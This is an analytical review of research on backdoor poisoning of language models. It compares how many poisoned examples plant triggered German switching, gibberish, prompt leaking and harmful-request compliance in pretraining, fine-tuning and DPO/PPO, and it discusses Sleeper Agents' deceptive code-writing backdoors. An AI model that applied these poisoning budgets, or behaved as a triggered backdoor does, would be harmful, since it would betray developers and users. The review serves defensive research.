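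Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of credit. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always appear together, so the model can attach the German habit to the task, which never comes up in ordinary chat. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the better predictor. They express the idea in a simple statistical model, in which the share of the habit that carries over to chat prompts with the trigger is

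*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qm*))

with *p* poisoned examples and *m* clean ones. The constants *a* and *c* reflect how hard it is to attach the habit to the task and to the trigger, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. With the team's illustrative values of 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *c*, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76%. With unrelated clean data the result stays at 3%. Since the team picked the constants for illustration, the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% proves nothing, but the prediction about unrelated data held up: when they replaced all the clean number lists with general instruction data, the German disappeared.

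This doesn't overturn the Llama result, because the poison is of a different kind. Souly and colleagues used poisoned answers that openly display the behavior, which a model can learn without any contrast. A small experiment by Clarke and colleagues shows the difference. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labeled as 7. The patch then fooled the classifier on those same digits almost every time, with or without clean data. On digits that the team had never poisoned, it worked 9.8% of the time without clean data and 60.5% after they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4. An attacker who wants compliance with requests that were not in the poison also needs the backdoor to spread beyond the poisoned cases, which makes the missing test with many clean refusals more interesting.

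Too much clean data could also weaken the hidden-German attack. With 500 poisoned examples, the best success rates fell from 10–24% with 25,000 clean examples to 0–2% with 200,000. The decline began around the point where batches averaged less than one poisoned example.

In 15 runs across five batch sizes, batches of 16, 32 and 64 never produced any German, while two of the three runs with batches of 256 reached 24%. This fits poorly with the gradient-step hypothesis, because smaller batches spread the poison over more steps and should have helped. But one poisoned example per batch can't be a general minimum either. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the German attack still worked at half that density, and the Llama experiment had about 34 poisoned examples among 100,000, or roughly one every 90 batches. The evidence on hidden signals comes almost entirely from LoRA fine-tuning of two small models,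 and nobody has shown the effect in pretraining.

### How far a fixed number carries over

Other teams have found the same pattern in fine-tuning, though with different numbers. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) trained Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, with poisoned answers that contained only a word of agreement. The attack's success rate leveled off at around 50 poisoned examples, largely regardless of dataset or model size. This is only a partial replication because the range of dataset sizes is narrower, and it leaves the same gap because the team also matched the number of refusals to the number of poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command. They likewise found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather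 than their share of the dataset, but no attack worked with fewer than 750.

The constant is therefore specific to the attack's goal and the training setup. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models with more than 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviors, such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier work found harder to plant.

The poisoned share of the data still matters to an attacker who only wants to make a model worse. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining data at random and measured how much the models' perplexity on clean text rose. This increase followed a power law in the poisoned share, so adding clean data without adding more poison would reduce it. They did not test backdoors.

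The largest gap in the pretraining result is that Souly and colleagues did not put those 72 models through realistic post-training. When they gave the poisoned Pythia models a mock version, using 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, the language-switching backdoor almost vanished. Those examples target the planted behavior far more directly than a developer could without knowing what to look for, so the test probably overstates how well ordinary post-training would remove a backdoor. Still, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor only in models that no developer would release as they stand, and a backdoor that lasts until release could require many more.

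## Triggered gibberish and language switching

Souly and colleagues planted the same backdoor, a switch from English to German, in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the two stages can be compared on the same goal. They consider the switch a harder test than gibberish. A model that switches to German has to stay coherent and change one thing about its answer, as a subtler attack would require, whereas a model that outputs gibberish has broken down. The switch is also easy to score because a program can tell German from English regardless of the answer's quality. A more capable model therefore doesn't score higher just for writing better.

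### The same backdoor at two stages

In the pretraining version of the language-switching attack, the team trained Pythia-6.9B on batches in which every example contained the trigger followed by 300 tokens of German. The attack success rate was high after about four of these batches, or about 4,100 poisoned examples.

This is an expensive way to plant the backdoor. Batches with a smaller share of poison needed fewer poisoned examples in total, so 4,100 is an upper limit for more diluted mixtures. There is also a lower limit, because diluted batches took slightly more training steps to work. A mixture with 10% poison in each batch therefore needed at least four poisoned batches, which contain about 410 poisoned examples. Its budget was somewhere between 410 and 4,100, and probably closer to 410 if the extra steps really were few. The range starts at about 1,000 for batches with 25% poison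 and at about 2,000 for batches with 50%. (These limits combine runs with different learning rates, but the number of fully poisoned batches needed hardly changed when the team went back to Pythia's original rates.)

In the fine-tuning version, the team added the trigger to some English questions and replaced the answers with German translations. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the translations so that the German would resemble its usual output. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo for one pass, with one example per batch, on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. For all three sizes, the ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Some of that range is probably noise, because the team ran most settings only twice, and most settings for the largest dataset only once. The learning rate had a larger effect than dataset size, though it had to increase sixteenfold to cut the number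 of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

| | Resumed pretraining, Pythia-6.9B | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Examples per batch | 1,024 | 1 |
| Share of a poisoned batch that is poison | 100% | 100% |
| Position of the poisoned batches | One after another | Scattered at random |
| Learning rate | The lowest in Pythia's schedule | Twice the service's base rate |
| Poisoned examples for a high ASR | About 4,100 | 50 to 90 |
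| Gradient steps on poison | About 4 | 50 to 90 |

The attack on fine-tuning appears to need 45 to 80 times fewer poisoned examples than the attack on pretraining, but 12 to 22 times as many gradient steps.

Both ratios depend heavily on batch size. The Pythia experiment added poison 1,024 examples at a time, so it could not have found that an attack needs as few as 90. A gradient step also averages over the whole batch. When all 1,024 examples train the same behavior, most of them only make that average more precise, and the model is still updated only once. GPT-3.5-turbo was trained in batches of one, so every poisoned example produced its own update, with no clean text to average against. Per example, this is close to the best arrangement for an attacker. OpenAI's service let the team choose that batch size, but few developers would train a large model that way.

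The models also differed when the attack began, since GPT-3.5-turbo could already answer questions and Pythia could only continue text. About 85% of each poisoned Pythia example was ordinary text unrelated to the backdoor. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, but Souly and colleagues suspect that it trains only a small set of added parameters.

So the gap doesn't show that pretraining needs dozens of times more poison than fine-tuning. The fine-tuning result does show that fewer than 100 examples in a customer's dataset can plant a working backdoor, even when the dataset has 100,000 entries. The effect of Tan and colleagues' one-word poison leveled off at a similar count, about 50. The closest pretraining figure for scattered poison is the 250 documents for gibberish, three to five times the number used on GPT-3.5-turbo. If the German switch behaved the same way when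 scattered, most of the gap would disappear. Souly and colleagues didn't test this in the models they trained from scratch, so it remains a guess.

Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the problem in either case. The poisoned Pythia model scored within about one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard benchmarks. It didn't switch languages on prompts without the trigger, though it sometimes did on phrases that resembled the trigger.

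### Can one example cause a denial of service?

Researchers often call the gibberish backdoor a denial-of-service attack because it stops the model from giving useful answers. Neither Souly and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues planted gibberish in fine-tuning data, so there are no matching counts of poisoned examples to compare between pretraining and fine-tuning, as there are for German. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) report a successful fine-tuning attack with a single poisoned example.

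One poisoning attack makes a model write far too much. Language models rarely produce answers longer than the longest ones in their instruction data. When researchers asked seven models for extremely long outputs in 125 different ways, the average answer stayed under 2,000 tokens. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service on nine ordinary examples and one very long, repetitive answer. Ten examples is the smallest dataset the service accepts, and the training cost less than a dollar.

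Before the attack, the models' answers to 100 requests for repetition averaged about 540 tokens. Afterwards, every answer reached the 16,384-token maximum. On ordinary prompts, the length and quality of answers hardly changed.

The single-example result is real, but it is a poor guide to how many examples a backdoor needs. The attack has no trigger, and the runaway answers appear only when someone asks for repetition. Even then, the model partly follows the request, repeating the right thing far too many times. The poisoned example also made up 10% of the dataset, and the model saw it five times. Gao and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples (one, three or five) but kept the total at ten, so they didn't test whether one example in 1,000 would work. Other teams' fixed-number results make that plausible, but those teams used tens of poisoned examples in datasets of at least 1,000.

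Even in this small setup, the result depended on the kind of text. With one poisoned example asking for a long article, a long program or a recursive pattern, outputs averaged fewer than 1,500 tokens. With three or more examples, the attack worked for the recursive pattern but still failed for articles and programs. Long repetition is apparently easy to teach because each new piece of text follows from the last by a simple rule.

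Gao and colleagues also built a triggered version of the attack, which used far more poisoned examples. They altered roughly 520 examples, or 1% of Alpaca, a public dataset of about 52,000 instruction pairs, and trained for three passes over the data. In four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, triggered answers averaged between about 3,000 and 9,600 tokens, compared with little more than 100 for the same prompts before the attack. When the team also changed the training objective to discourage the models from ending their answers, the averages rose to between 13,700 and 16,384 tokens.

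These 520 examples aren't comparable with the 50 to 90 German answers either. Both versions of the attack removed the marker that shows where an answer ends, and the stronger one rewrote the training algorithm, so the attacker has to be the person training the model. The victim is someone who downloads the model afterwards, so inspecting the victim's own data wouldn't help. The 520 figure is also not a measured minimum, since the main experiments used only the 1% rate. Poisoning at the same rate made a coding model write an endless loop in every triggered test. For models that operate a computer or shop online, the team poisoned 20% of the data.

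### What ordinary clean text does to the German backdoor

A customer may deploy a model straight after fine-tuning, but a pretrained model goes through much more training first. Souly and colleagues first tested the effect of continued pretraining. They put five fully poisoned batches into Pythia after batch 142,000, then trained on ordinary text for the remaining 995 batches of the schedule. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so going from 100 to 1,000 batches lowered it about as much as going from 10 to 100. At the end, the backdoor still worked some of the time.

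The clean text also made the backdoor more precise. The model soon stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger but still reacted to the trigger itself. A tester who tries suspicious phrases would therefore be more likely to find the backdoor just after the poisoning than a few hundred batches later. Souly and colleagues point out that this gives an attacker a reason to prefer poisoning earlier in training.

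However, later clean training can weaken a backdoor that was learned early, and the experiments give little evidence of how much. In a second test, the team poisoned the model from the halfway point until the ASR was close to 100%, then trained it on at least 1,700 clean batches. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the batches. The ASR for one mixture fell faster than for another at first but ended up higher. With only three mixtures, the team declined to draw a general rule. The 1,700 batches are little more than 1% of Pythia's full run, whereas poison that arrived at the halfway point of that run would be followed by 72,000 clean batches. A backdoor from poison scattered throughout training would fade less, because new poisoned examples would keep arriving until the end.

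### Simulated alignment

The team's mock post-training treated German answers as the bad behavior. It used up to 2,000 corrective examples, German questions with English answers.

The tests on GPT-3.5-turbo started with two models, one poisoned with 90 examples out of 10,000 and the other with 180. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples were enough to weaken the backdoor sharply. With 100 or more, the attack success rate fell below 30%, but not to zero. Removing most of the backdoor therefore took about as many examples as planting it.

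Pythia had never learned to answer questions, so the researchers first used Alpaca to teach some copies to follow instructions. They then trained copies with and without this instruction tuning on all 2,000 corrective examples for 250 gradient steps. The attack success rate dropped almost to zero in both cases.

The backdoor partly survived the 995 batches of ordinary pretraining text, which contained about a million sequences, or 2.1 billion tokens. The corrective set had one five-hundredth as many examples, yet it nearly erased the backdoor. The learning rates and training methods differed, so the exact ratio is not very informative, but the kind of clean data clearly matters more than the amount.

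The corrective examples discourage German altogether, so this is not a test of normal post-training. No real developer would want to discourage German, because users who write in German expect German answers, and a normal multilingual dataset would include many such exchanges. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues group the result with earlier evidence that pretraining attacks do not persist through post-training, but in their discussion they correctly say that their work has not assessed persistence through realistic post-training.

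### Gibberish after instruction tuning and DPO

In the more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on poisoned data, then applied instruction tuning and DPO with two public datasets, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The poison consisted of short conversations in which the trigger leads to random characters. They assumed the attacker doesn't know how the developer will mark the turns of a conversation, so they wrote the poison in the formats of five other models, not the one they would use later. The backdoor still carried over to the new format.

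They repeated the gibberish attack at four poison rates.

| Poison rate | Poisoned tokens (of 100 billion) | Triggered gibberish after instruction tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | Up to 100% of responses |
| 0.01% | 10 million | Similar to 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 1 million | Clearly above an unpoisoned model |
| 0.0001% | 100,000 | No clear effect |

Each reply was a string of 256 random bytes, so a whole conversation was probably no longer than about 400 tokens. At that length, the 0.001% budget of a million tokens is at least 2,500 poisoned examples, ten times the 250 that sufficed in the models Souly and colleagues tested before any post-training. But the two budgets are consistent when measured in tokens, so gibberish may need hardly any extra poison to survive post-training.

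Prompt leaking, in which the trigger makes the model repeat its private instructions, also survived. The team measured what share of the prompt appeared in the response. The comparison was harder than for gibberish because unpoisoned models also leak their prompts when asked cleverly enough. In the larger models, the backdoor revealed more of the prompt than a handwritten extraction attack did on clean models of the same size, but in the smallest model it revealed slightly less.

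Zhang and colleagues tested prompt leaking only at 0.1%, or 100 million tokens. They tested lower rates with gibberish because it was their strongest attack. The minimum rate for prompt leaking could therefore be anywhere at or below 0.1%, so the published figures of 0.001% for gibberish and 0.1% for prompt leaking don't show that prompt leaking needs a hundred times more poison.

### Why the German backdoor vanished and gibberish stayed

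The most likely explanation is that a model changes most when it trains on examples it gets wrong. A model that answers German questions in German gets every corrective example wrong at first, and each correction makes it less likely to produce German at all, even after the trigger.

Ordinary instruction data does little to remove a gibberish backdoor because it teaches the model to write readable responses, which the poisoned model already does when the trigger is absent. Zhang and colleagues found that without the trigger, the poisoned and clean models produced gibberish equally rarely. Training therefore has almost nothing to correct, and the model keeps the association between the trigger and random characters. The same reasoning applies to prompt leaking, since neither dataset included examples meant to teach the model to keep its instructions secret. It is also consistent with the team's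 results for harmful compliance, the one attack that did not persist, because safety training directly opposes that behavior.

Other results only partly support this. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, which produces an attacker's command, hardly changed during later training that never addressed it. With the ordinary-text trigger and 32 attempts per prompt, its success rate stayed between 91% and 93% from instruction tuning through DPO and reinforcement learning. But in the Llama experiments, the 100,000 ordinary examples that followed early poison nearly wiped out a backdoor for harmful compliance, although by the explanation above, harmless requests with normal answers should not have affected it. Enough unrelated training can apparently remove a backdoor too, at least a shallow one created by a few dozen or a few hundred poisoned examples.

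No experiment isolates the cause, because the German and gibberish tests used different models, amounts of poison and kinds of later training. The post-training that gibberish survived was also light by commercial standards. Zhang and colleagues used two public datasets on models that had completed only 5% of the original pretraining, whereas Olmo 3's Instruct model was trained on more than two million instruction pairs.

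If the explanation is right, a defender needs to know different things to remove the two backdoors. Training on examples without the trigger worked against the German switch, so guessing the behavior was enough. Guessing that a model might produce gibberish doesn't help in the same way, because the model already answers normal prompts normally. Corrective examples would need prompts that set off the gibberish, so the defender would have to find the trigger or something very close to it.

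## Compliance with harmful requests through pretraining or instruction data

After safety training, a model refuses to help with a fraud or a break-in. An attacker may want it to help anyone who adds the trigger but keep refusing everyone else. Researchers call this a jailbreak backdoor, a jailbreak being any way of getting a model past its safety training. Unlike producing gibberish, complying with harmful requests is a behavior that post-training is designed to prevent.

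### Why pretraining is an awkward place to plant it

Souly and colleagues point out that a pretrained model hasn't learned to refuse anything, so the trigger has no refusal behavior to override. This probably also means the model learns less from the poison. In a gibberish document, only the trigger indicates that random characters will follow, so learning what it means greatly improves the model's predictions. In a jailbreak document, the harmful question already makes a harmful answer likely, so the trigger adds little. The attacker is trying to teach an exception to refusal before the model has learned to refuse, and the examples that later teach refusal never contain the trigger.

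The lack of refusals in pretrained models also makes the attack expensive to study, because researchers have to finish pretraining and then safety training before they can see whether the trigger makes a difference. Souly and colleagues considered a jailbreak the ideal goal for their Pythia experiments but chose the German switch because of this expense. Their figure of 250 documents is for an attack that produces gibberish, so it is not evidence of how many documents a jailbreak would take.

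(In a recipe like Olmo 3's, with older instruction data in midtraining, a model may meet some refusals before instruction tuning starts.)

### A pretraining attack that did not last

Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining dataset with conversations in which a user makes a harmful request followed by a trigger and the assistant helps. That is 100 million tokens, or about half a million poisoned examples at 200 tokens each. They pretrained models of five sizes on this data, applied instruction tuning and DPO, and then gave the models harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, with the trigger added. They evaluated the responses with a safety classifier.

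The poisoned models were not consistently less safe than the clean ones, so the attack clearly failed even by the team's loose standard for persistence. The poisoning budget was not small, since the command-running backdoor of Hu and colleagues survived all of post-training at the same poison rate.

Still, the poisoned models retained some of the association between the trigger and the behavior, though they could not turn it into a usable answer. When the prompt contained the trigger, they often produced incoherent text with occasional hints of unsafe content. The classifier was designed to detect harmful answers, so this output didn't count as a success.

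Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak. Because the pretraining run was short, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, below the 56% of the fully trained OLMo model with 1 billion parameters. They say a more capable model might learn the pattern properly if given enough poison, but they leave the question open. They did not test a poisoning budget above 0.1% for any goal.

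The choice of data may also have helped the defense, because the harmful requests in the poison and the examples for safety training both came from HH-RLHF. The safety training therefore covered the same kinds of request as the poison, and possibly some of the same requests. A real attacker writing web pages would not know which requests the developer would later use. The match here was unusually close, and it is unknown whether a looser one would have left more of the backdoor in place.

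The number of poisoned pretraining examples needed to make a model comply with harmful requests is unknown. Half a million were not enough for small, undertrained models that then went through light safety training, but one result at one poison rate doesn't prove that the attack can't work.

### Ninety poisoned refusals

Models learn to refuse during instruction tuning, so poison at this stage can teach refusal and its exception together. The model sees thousands of harmful requests followed by refusals, and a few that contain the trigger and are followed by compliance. This makes the trigger the best predictor of which response follows, which it never was in pretraining.

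Sanderson and colleagues got a success rate above 90% with 90 poisoned examples among 24,500. They chose the examples at random and used an ordinary English phrase as the trigger. Without the trigger, the models almost never complied. The only smaller amount they tried was about 22 examples, or 0.5% of the refusals, so the number needed could be well under 90.

An attacker might need more poisoned examples against a developer with as many safety examples as Olmo 3, which has 110,000. If success depends on the number of poisoned examples, 90 would still be enough. If it depends on their share of the refusals, the attacker would need 2% of 110,000, or 2,200. Without a test that varies the number of clean refusals, we can't tell which figure is right. Even 2,200 is only about 0.1% of the whole dataset and less than a hundredth of the half million examples that failed in pretraining.

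### What clean preference training removes

Most developers continue training after instruction tuning. Sanderson and colleagues further trained their poisoned models with DPO or PPO, using unpoisoned preference pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF.

| Poisoned refusals in the instruction data | Clean training afterwards | Models | ASR at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 22 | DPO | Every size tested | Near zero |
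| Up to 180 | DPO | Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | 0% |
| 90 | PPO | Every size tested | Near zero |

The DPO result is strong for the smallest model but fairly weak for the others, which started from only about 22 poisoned examples. The PPO result is stronger on this point because the experiments used 90 examples throughout and included models with up to 8 billion parameters.

The backdoor disappeared even though some of the settings worked against removing it. DPO used a tenth of the learning rate used for instruction tuning, and PPO trained only a LoRA adapter. Both methods also penalize moving too far from the starting model, which was the poisoned one.

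Other settings helped. The preference dataset was entirely about harmlessness, whereas a general-purpose one would also cover coding, writing and other topics, with fewer pairs that teach refusal. The triggers were ordinary phrases, so the models may have come to treat a triggered request as another harmful request with an extra sentence attached. A backdoor tied to a rare string might be less affected by that training, but the experiment didn't test rare strings.

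Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. Their main evidence is that the success rate rises sharply if the preference data is also poisoned. But in those runs the backdoor never went through clean preference training. The runs show that more poisoned data can preserve a backdoor, but not that a backdoor remains after clean preference training.

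A three-stage experiment by the same team better tests whether clean DPO removes the backdoor or only deactivates it. The team poisoned the instruction data, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not return in either Llama-3 8B or Qwen3-8B, which looks more like removal than deactivation. The result isn't conclusive, because a poisoned reward model is a weak attack by itself and a stronger attack might have restored the backdoor. The practical result for a developer is the same either way, because 90 poisoned refusals followed by clean training on harmlessness did not produce a model that helps with crimes when triggered.

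### Fine-tuning a finished model

A customer who fine-tunes a finished model usually has no such stage afterwards. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further fine-tuning could undo a model's safety training, and Sanderson and colleagues cite this work as a sign of how fragile that training is. In 2024, Bowen and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on finished models.

Researchers have since moved from showing that the attack is possible to measuring how many examples it takes and whether the model still behaves well without the trigger. Souly and colleagues needed a few dozen poisoned examples for Llama, along with an equal number of refusals to teach the model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger is present. Training on harmful answers alone can make a model comply with everyone, which a customer would soon notice. A developer's instruction data already contains many refusals,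 but a company's support transcripts probably contain none, so an attacker who poisons the transcripts would have to plant refusals too. An attack that needs thirty poisoned examples would then require sixty planted examples, which is still a small number, and the refusals would look like a safety measure.

Ordinary checks may not reveal a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested one poisoned model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, with harmless questions that sound dangerous. It refused 39% of them, compared with 6% for the original model and 29% for a model fine-tuned without poison. A customer could easily conclude that the backdoored model was the most cautious of the three. On easy science questions, the original model scored 95%, the poisoned model 75% and the clean fine-tuned model 50%. Each score comes from 100 questions. The fine-tuning data itself caused most of the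 drop in quality, so a drop did not indicate poisoning.

Poisoned data doesn't need to contain harmful answers. In the one-word attack by Tan and colleagues at the security company hydrox.ai, the poisoned examples were harmful requests that the model normally refuses, answered only with a word of agreement. With about 50 of these examples, the Llama models gave that word almost every time the prompt contained the trigger, and in 60% to 80% of cases they went on to give a harmful answer. Without the trigger, they complied less than 15% of the time.

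A finished model already has enough knowledge to answer many harmful requests, but it has been trained to refuse them. Once its answer begins with agreement, a refusal is unlikely to follow. An innocent-looking label that trains the model to begin this way can therefore make it comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning. The same trick would make little sense in pretraining, because the model hasn't yet been trained to refuse.

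GPT-3.5-turbo, by contrast, learned to give the word and then stop, so the attack success rate stayed near zero with up to 400 poisoned examples. In the smaller of two datasets, the trigger made the model safer, reducing its compliance with harmful requests from about 15% to almost none.

Tan and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5-turbo's resistance to its stronger safety training. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to copy the training answer exactly, including stopping after one word. Souly and colleagues trained the same model on complete harmful answers, and it complied when there were enough of them, so its safety training evidently wasn't an absolute barrier. Tan and colleagues' result therefore shouldn't reassure anyone whose dataset might contain longer poisoned answers.

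The researchers also tried using the one-word answer only on harmless requests, so the dataset contained no harmful text. This attack was much weaker. The smaller Llama model complied with about 20% of harmful requests with the trigger and about 5% without it. The models needed around 150 poisoned examples to produce the word reliably.

All these success rates come from tests immediately after fine-tuning, which is the right time to test a model that a customer will deploy as is. Both Llama models date from 2024 and GPT-3.5-turbo is older, so the exact counts may not carry over to the models that companies fine-tune today.

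### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) seems to contradict the finding that clean training removes backdoors. In this study, Hubinger and colleagues gave models from Anthropic's Claude family hidden behaviors and then tried to train them away. According to a review of the study in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on prompts chosen to draw out the bad behavior) did not reliably remove this behavior. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger, so that similar prompts no longer set off the behavior.

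The most important difference from the jailbreak experiments is the backdoored behavior, which here is writing insecure code for harmless programming requests. A jailbreak backdoor affects the same requests that safety training covers. Writing insecure code doesn't involve refusal, so a model can become very good at refusing and still write insecure code when the trigger appears. As with gibberish, safety training has little to correct when the trigger is absent.

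The amount of poison also differs. Zhang and colleagues object that the Sleeper Agents models acquired their backdoors after pretraining, in a separate fine-tuning stage with large amounts of malicious data. It's hard to imagine an outsider with such access. Sleeper Agents examines what happens once a model has thoroughly learned a backdoor, and gives no figure for the minimum number of examples an attacker needs.

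Model size is the difference that should worry a developer most. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised safety training was the most effective remedy they tried, especially on smaller models. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that large models, reinforcement learning and hidden reasoning may be closer to real practice than their own tests. Sanderson and colleagues' largest model has 8 billion parameters, so their jailbreak backdoor may have vanished partly because the models were small. Their experiments don't rule this out.

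*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a jailbreak backdoor that survives further safety training in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Five older attacks either had limited success or failed against the defenses tested. The attacker in this study runs the training and distributes the finished model, so the result applies to people who download models from strangers. The paper doesn't establish how many poisoned examples an attacker would need if they could only slip them into another company's dataset.

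### A small dataset, or the last word on refusals

This backdoor is easiest to plant in a customer's fine-tuning dataset, and the experiments suggest that this is due more to the dataset's position in the training sequence than to its small size. Dataset size hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor Llama, whereas one round of clean preference training undid Sanderson and colleagues' attack.

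Later training on harmless requests can also gradually remove a backdoor, but in Souly and colleagues' Llama experiments this took up to 100,000 examples, and few customers have that many. Training on harmful requests targets the behavior itself and is probably much more efficient, although no experiment compares the two directly.

An attack with this goal therefore needs few poisoned examples at the last stage that trains the model on refusals, which may not be the last stage of training. A developer might finish with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which would leave refusals mostly unchanged. If the developer's preference data also contained few harmful requests, the instruction data would in effect be the last to shape refusals, and the relevant number of poisoned examples would again be around 90. Assessing how exposed an instruction dataset is therefore requires checking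 how many harmful requests appear in later training.

One advantage of a small dataset for the attacker is that it may contain no genuine refusals to counteract the poisoned examples. A dataset of two million instruction pairs contains thousands of such refusals, whereas the attacker's examples may be the only ones in a company's file of billing questions that mention anything harmful. The company also deploys the model right after training it on that file.

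## Compliance with harmful requests through preference data

Clean preference training nearly erased the backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted in their instruction data, but an attacker who can edit the preference data can use the same kind of training to plant a backdoor. When a preference pair concerns a harmful request, the safer response is usually marked as better. The attacker adds the trigger to the request and swaps the labels, so that training favors the more harmful response whenever the trigger is present.

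Most research on this attack uses the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which makes the budgets easier to compare. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of that part as 42,537 pairs, so 1% is about 425 pairs.

### What a flipped pair does in DPO

DPO adjusts the language model to minimize this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

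loss = −log σ(*m*), where *m* = β × [log(π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*⁺ is the response marked as better and *y*⁻ is the one marked as worse. π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives response *y* to prompt *x*, and π₀ is the same probability before DPO began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin *m* measures how far training has shifted the model towards *y*⁺ and away from *y*⁻. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point, and Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning was more effective when this constraint was weaker.

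Each pair's influence on the model is proportional to 1 − σ(*m*). At the start, the margin *m* is 0 for every pair, so this weight is 0.5. Suppose training on clean pairs has raised the margin for a typical pair to 2, lowering its weight to 0.12. If the trigger doesn't yet affect the model, a flipped pair of the same kind has a margin of −2 and a weight of 0.88. The flipped pair then has about seven times as much influence as a clean pair, and the model can fit both kinds by learning what the trigger means. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) builds on this view by treating each flipped label as a change to the gradient and selecting which labels to flip.

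Poisoning DPO data may not produce the harmful answers an attacker wants. The loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two responses, so the model can reduce it by making the refusal less likely without making the harmful answer much more likely. In an experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the pairs favored responses with a negative attitude to AI. The models learned to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all of those pairs, but their responses to new prompts only partly reflected this preference.

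### Why PPO needs more poison

With PPO, the preference pairs train a separate reward model, *r*, which gives any response a score. Its loss resembles the one for DPO:

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))

The language model then writes its own responses to a set of prompts, and training adjusts it to maximize

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where *y* is now a response the language model wrote. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from its starting point.

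A flipped pair changes only the reward model, *r*. For the backdoor to reach the language model, the trigger has to appear in the PPO prompts, and the language model has to write a harmful response for the reward model to score highly. The difference in score must also outweigh the KL penalty. The attacker controls none of the responses at this stage.

A well-trained model rarely writes the response the attacker needs. Imagine that it complies with one triggered request in 1,000 and answers 2,000 of them during PPO. The corrupted reward model gets about two chances to reward compliance. If the model already complied 90% of the time, there would be 1,800 chances. (These figures are only an illustration.)

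### The early budgets

Rando and Tramèr (2023) introduced this attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* and measured its two steps separately. Their attacker is a paid annotator who writes harmful prompts and ranks the responses. They flipped the preferences in randomly chosen pairs and trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Without poison, the smaller reward model gave the safer response the higher score in 73% of test pairs. After training with 212 poisoned pairs (0.5%), it still did so in about 74% of pairs with ordinary prompts, but in only 42.5% of pairs with triggered ones. Rando and Tramèr describe this as enough to break the model, which is true if breaking it means that it no longer recognizes safe responses. But 42.5% is closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to the roughly 27% that a complete reversal would give. The reward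 model came close to a complete reversal (28%) only with 5% poison.

The language model acquired the backdoor at the same rate. With one pass of PPO, the attacker had to poison at least 5% of the pairs, or about 2,130, for language models of both sizes. Pathmanathan and colleagues cite this result as "at least 4%" in one place and 3–4% in another, but 4% was not enough in the standard setup. Poisoning 3% worked with a second pass of PPO, though less well than 5% with one pass. Poisoning 3% also worked when the attacker poisoned only conversations about murder, but that backdoor had limited effect on other topics.

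Rando and Tramèr infer from the two-pass result that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. Two passes over data with 3% poison show the model more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5% (about 2,550 against 2,130), yet the backdoor was weaker. However, the reward model in the 3% run had also trained on less poison, which could explain the weaker backdoor equally well.

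Rando and Tramèr's result depends on developers using the same prompts for the reward model and for PPO. If a developer used new prompts for PPO, they would not contain the trigger, so PPO would not train the model to respond to it. Having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the responses would also obstruct the attack. They mention this option but didn't test it.

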